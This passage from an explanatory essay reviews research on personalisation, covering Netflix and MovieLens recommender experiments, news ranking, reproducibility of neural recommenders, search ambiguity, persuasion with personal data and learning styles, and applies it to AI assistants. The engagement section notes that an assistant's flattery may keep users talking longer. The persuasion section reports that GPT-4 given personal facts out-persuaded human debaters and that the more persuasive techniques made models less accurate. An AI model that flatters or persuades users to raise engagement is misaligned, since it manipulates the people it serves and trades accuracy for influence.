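The older method, matrix factorisation, learns a short list of numbers for each user and each title from records of who watched what. Netflix used this kind of method about ten years ago. Matrix factorisation already achieves eight points of the 12-point gain over the popularity list.

These estimates are less certain than the check suggests, because replacing the whole recommender is a much bigger change than any in the experiment. The popularity list may also not be the best single list, since its top titles may all appeal to the same people and a list covering more tastes might keep more users watching. The true losses could be larger, though, because the model doesn't account for users losing trust in a worse recommender. Netflix employed or paid all of the researchers.

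Titles of middling popularity gained most from being shown to the right people. Almost everyone likes the biggest hits, so it matters little who sees them recommended. The researchers suggest that the smallest titles may be too niche to target well. Titles in the middle appeal to a sizeable but specific group who might not find them on their own. This pattern matches the formula for two options, in which the gain shrinks when one option is far ahead on average.

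### A news site and a film site

*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) reports a 34-day test on about 58,000 subscribers to the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten. It began at the end of November 2023. Half of the subscribers got the usual front page on their phones, with most articles ranked by popularity, recency and past clicks. For the other half, a prediction of each reader's interest made up 20% of the ranking score.

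| Average per reader over the test | Usual ranking | With 20% personalisation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles seen on the front page | 22.5 | 19.8 | −11.7% |
| Articles opened | 11.8 | 11.9 | +1.2% |
| Share of seen articles that readers opened | 52.4% | 60.1% | +14.6% |

The share of articles opened rose mainly because readers scrolled past fewer of them. If readers had still seen 22.5 articles each, the share would have risen only to about 53%. Holzleitner and colleagues reasonably interpret the reduced scrolling as less effort for the reader, but it spared the average reader fewer than three headlines over a month. The personalised ranking did not appear to lead readers to click on articles that disappointed them. Readers in both groups abandoned 1.5% of the articles they opened and read about as far into each one.

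The most active readers benefited most, with the share of articles they opened rising by 21%, compared with 10% for the least active. This may be because the system had more data on the most active readers. Their share also had more room to rise. With the usual ranking, they opened 45% of the articles they saw, while the least active opened 61%.

A field experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films, shows that a recommendation can influence people independently of how well the film suits them. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, took the 750 unseen films that the site rated highest for each user and divided them at random into three equally suitable sets. The site could recommend films from the first set, ask users how much they expected to like films from the second without recommending them, and do neither with the third.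 The study followed 1,006 people for about six months.

In the researchers' main analysis, users watched about 1.2% of the films that the site neither asked about nor recommended, 1.4% of those it only asked about and 3.2% of those it could recommend. Reminding users that a film exists therefore had a small effect, and recommending it had a much larger one. Recommendations also made users more likely to look up a film's details, and reduced uncertainty most when users had been very unsure about a film.

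The experiment shows that a system hasn't necessarily chosen well just because people watch what it recommends. The same caution applies when an assistant says "you'd love this restaurant" and the user books a table. The experiment doesn't measure the gain from personalisation, since all the films suited the users equally well.

### How weak baselines exaggerated progress

A new method can look impressive because researchers compared it with a poor alternative. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural-network recommenders from papers at leading conferences and could reproduce the results of only seven. Six of those seven often did worse than simple, properly tuned methods, such as recommending what similar users had chosen.

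One of the seven was a system called Collaborative Memory Networks. To test each method, the researchers hid one of each user's chosen items and checked whether it was among the method's top five suggestions.

| Dataset | Popularity list | What similar users chose | Neural method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteULike (research papers) | 18% | 82% | 81% |
| Pinterest (images) | 17% | 69% | 69% |
| Epinions (products) | 54% | 35% | 42% |

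For research papers and images, knowing the user's past choices made the suggestions at least four times as accurate, but the simple method achieved all of that improvement. On Epinions, where choices were concentrated on a few popular items, the popularity list beat every personalised method. The paper that introduced the neural method had not compared it with a popularity list. Weak baselines had therefore exaggerated the benefit of new methods more than the benefit of knowing the user, although on Epinions the lack of a popularity list hid that personalisation made the suggestions worse.

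*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) found a similar problem in five systems that try to infer what a user is currently trying to do, such as comparing products or just browsing. Each consistently lost to at least one tuned traditional method. The original paper for one system also used flawed music data, in which the training data included some of the test answers for 17,290 of 23,566 users.

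Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, reviewed 51 papers from a conference track on checking recommender-system results. They conclude that the track has made research more transparent, but that the checks mostly rely on the same few datasets and measures as the original work.

Zielnicki and colleagues argue that their Netflix results answer the 2019 criticism, because the current system beats the older personalised method by 4%. However, they used a basic, untuned version of the older method, which is one of the practices that Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues had criticised. A tuned version might have closed some of the gap. The 12% gain over the popularity list isn't affected by this problem, since the list has hardly any settings to tune.

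A simple method can also beat a user model written by a language model. In *When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation*, Sabouri, Hamidian and colleagues (2026) tested which of two descriptions of users' tastes better predicted what 10,000 users of a streaming service watched later. One was a language model's summary of what each person liked to watch, and the other was the average of the embeddings of the titles that person had watched.

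With the written summaries, the top ten suggestions contained 31% fewer of the titles that people went on to watch. The summaries did better only for the 18% of users who later watched nothing they had seen before. Their top ten contained 19% more of the titles they went on to watch, though that difference could be due to chance. Their top hundred contained 9.5% more, which was statistically significant. This is probably because a summary keeps general themes but loses particular titles, which helps with new interests but not with established habits.

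The memory of an assistant like ChatGPT is also partly a summary written by a language model, so it may lose useful details in the same way. When someone asks what to read next, a list of the novels they have finished is more helpful than a note that they enjoy Scandinavian crime fiction.

### Why engagement is not the same as benefit

Nearly all of these studies measure what people click on or watch. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Jugovac, 2019) reviews field tests and explains why such figures can mislead even the company that collects them. A system may recommend things people would have bought anyway. In one test at Google News, better recommendations received about 30% more clicks, but total clicks on the site did not increase because the recommendations had drawn clicks away from other parts of the page.

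Netflix once reported that 75% of what people watched came from some sort of recommendation. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that replacing the recommender with random suggestions would reduce engagement by only 16%. The figures come from different years, but they differ mainly because the first counts everything people watched after a recommendation, while the second counts only what they would not have watched otherwise.

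Even extra viewing may not be good for the viewer. Someone who watches an episode every night may be enjoying the series or putting off sleep. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about how much users benefit, because their model predicts what people choose without explaining why. Holzleitner and colleagues mention a study of a Japanese news app in which low-quality articles often got many clicks, but readers were less likely to finish them.

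Engagement is an even worse measure for an assistant. A wrong Git command may lead a user to send five more messages, when the right one might have ended the conversation. Flattery may also keep users talking longer. Recommender studies are therefore good evidence that user models can predict what people will choose, but weaker evidence that people are better off as a result.

### Searches with more than one meaning

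Research on web search looked more directly at what people wanted. In *Potential for Personalization*, Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz (2010) give the example of searching for "CHI". A researcher might want pages about computer-human interaction, an investor the price of a fund with that symbol, and someone interested in acupuncture pages about the body's energy, or ch'i. The researchers asked people to rate search results for 699 queries by whether they personally would want them. They also studied clicks from about 2.4 million queries and compared search results with the files on people's own computers.

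The potential for personalization is how much better a search engine could do with a separate ranking for each person than with one ranking for everyone. Suppose a page is worth 1 to the person who wants it if it comes first, 1/2 if second and 1/3 if third. With separate rankings, everyone gets 1. The table shows the best a shared ranking can do.

| Who is searching for "CHI" | Average value of the best shared ranking | Potential for personalization |
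|---|---|---|
| Everyone wants the same page | 1.00 | 0 |
| 80% want one page, 10% another and 10% a third | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| A third want each page | 0.61 | 0.39 |

This is the same as the gain over the best single answer, with rankings in place of answers. The loss from sharing one ranking is limited because a results page works like a branching answer, and users who want the acupuncture page can still find it further down. A real search engine's ranking may also be worse than the best shared one, in which case improving it for everyone would close part of the gap without any knowledge of the user.

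People rated search results very differently, even when their needs sounded almost the same, such as "key papers" and "important papers" in human-computer interaction. But in *To Personalize or Not to Personalize*, Teevan, Dumais and Liebling (2008) found that for some queries everyone was looking for the same thing, and they built models to predict which queries would benefit from personalisation.

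One of the signals they used was click entropy, according to an excerpt in the blog post *To personalize or not to personalize* (2008). If *pᵢ* is the share of clicks that go to result *i*, the click entropy is

−Σᵢ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*.

Click entropy is 0 if everyone clicks on the same result and 2 if clicks are split equally among four. High entropy suggests that people want different things, but Teevan and colleagues warn that clicks also vary for other reasons. For example, if the results are poor, people looking for the same page may try several of them.

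An ambiguous query can sometimes be resolved without a stored profile. Dumais (2016) gives the example of "SIGIR", which can mean a conference on information retrieval or the US Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction. The user's previous searches can show which one they mean, as can their location if they are at the conference or in Washington. Similarly, an assistant can often tell what a user means from the current conversation.

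### Political persuasion

Personal data seems likely to help with political persuasion, because people's values differ so much. Two experiments from 2025 reached different results on how much it helps a language model persuade someone. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate an issue online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received a few facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64% of the cases where one of the two did better. Without them, it was not clearly more persuasive than people.

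*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) covered 19 models, 707 political issues and nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Using personal information changed people's opinions by less than one additional percentage point. Other techniques did far more, with some instructions making the models up to 27% more persuasive and extra training up to 51%.

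The results conflict less than they seem to, because the 64% figure compares GPT-4 with human debaters, not with the same model lacking the personal facts. The larger study compared models with and without those facts and had many more participants, so it is the better guide to the average gain. It doesn't rule out larger effects from richer information than a few facts about each person.

One likely reason for the small gain is that the same arguments work on most people. The most persuasive models in the larger study used many factual claims, and a strong set of claims may be the best choice for both young and old people. In that case there is little crossover, as in the Walmart flu-message trial, where the best single message did nearly as well as messages chosen for each person. Persuasion is also a poor measure of benefit, because the techniques that made the models more persuasive also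 tended to make them less accurate.

### Learning styles

Many teachers believe that students learn better when lessons match their learning style, for example when "visual" learners get diagrams and "verbal" learners get text. *Learning Styles* (Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues, 2008) describes the evidence needed to prove this. Researchers would have to sort students by style, randomly assign them to different kinds of lesson and give them all the same test. The results would have to show a crossover, with visual learners scoring higher after diagrams and verbal learners scoring higher after text. If both groups did best with diagrams, every student should get diagrams, even if visual learners benefited more.

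Pashler and colleagues found very few studies with a suitable design for testing whether students learn better when teaching matches their learning style, and several of those contradicted the theory. They concluded that there was too little evidence to justify using learning styles in schools. They did not dispute that people have preferences about how to learn, but they thought research had not shown that following those preferences improves learning.

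A student's prior knowledge is a better reason to change a lesson than their learning style. In *The Expertise Reversal Effect*, Kalyuga, Ayres and colleagues (2003) describe how detailed guidance that helps beginners can become useless or even harmful for more experienced learners. The Git example showed the same kind of crossover between beginners and experienced programmers. An assistant that stores "is a visual learner" can reasonably offer more diagrams if the user enjoys them, but knowing that the user has never studied algebra should have a larger effect on learning.

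### Which conditions hold for an assistant

User models have worked best where people's tastes differ, feedback is plentiful, mistakes do little harm and the request leaves much unspecified. Some requests to an assistant meet these conditions, such as what to read on holiday or where to go for dinner. Such requests also have too many options for a branching answer to cover. A request to convert miles to kilometres meets almost none of the conditions.

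Users also usually tell an assistant more about what they want than they tell a recommender or a search engine. Netflix has to fill its home page before the user has asked for anything, and a search engine may receive only two or three words. A user who asks an assistant for help often explains the situation and can add more in the next message. This fits Hong and colleagues' finding that profiles helped less in longer conversations.

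Feedback is the condition hardest for assistants to meet. Netflix can record what millions of people watch from the same catalogue. When Zielnicki and colleagues fitted their model to only 1% of the two million users, the share of variation in the experiment it explained fell by nearly 60%. Assistants have many users too, but they rarely ask exactly the same question or receive the same answer, so it is harder to learn from one person what will suit another. Most answers also get no rating.

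An assistant can partly make up for this by using descriptions instead of records of choices. Zielnicki and colleagues also tested a version of their model that relied on descriptions of each title, such as its genre, cast and human-written tags. This version explained 65% of the variation, compared with 73% for the main version, but it performed better until the main version had data from about 600,000 users. Reviews had a similar advantage over clicks in Cruz and colleagues' study.

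A recommender can be wrong about most of its suggestions and still be useful, because it makes many at once and the user can ignore the bad ones. If each of 25 titles has an independent 5% chance of appealing to a user, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. An assistant that gives a single answer has only one chance, and the user may not notice that the answer is wrong for them. When the assistant is guessing at someone's tastes, it can offer several different suggestions, as a recommender does.

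Facts such as a nut allergy or kidney disease are among the strongest reasons to use a user model, but mistakes about them can seriously harm the user, and the assistant may never get any feedback. Recommender research is of little help in such cases because its methods are designed to predict tastes from many small choices.
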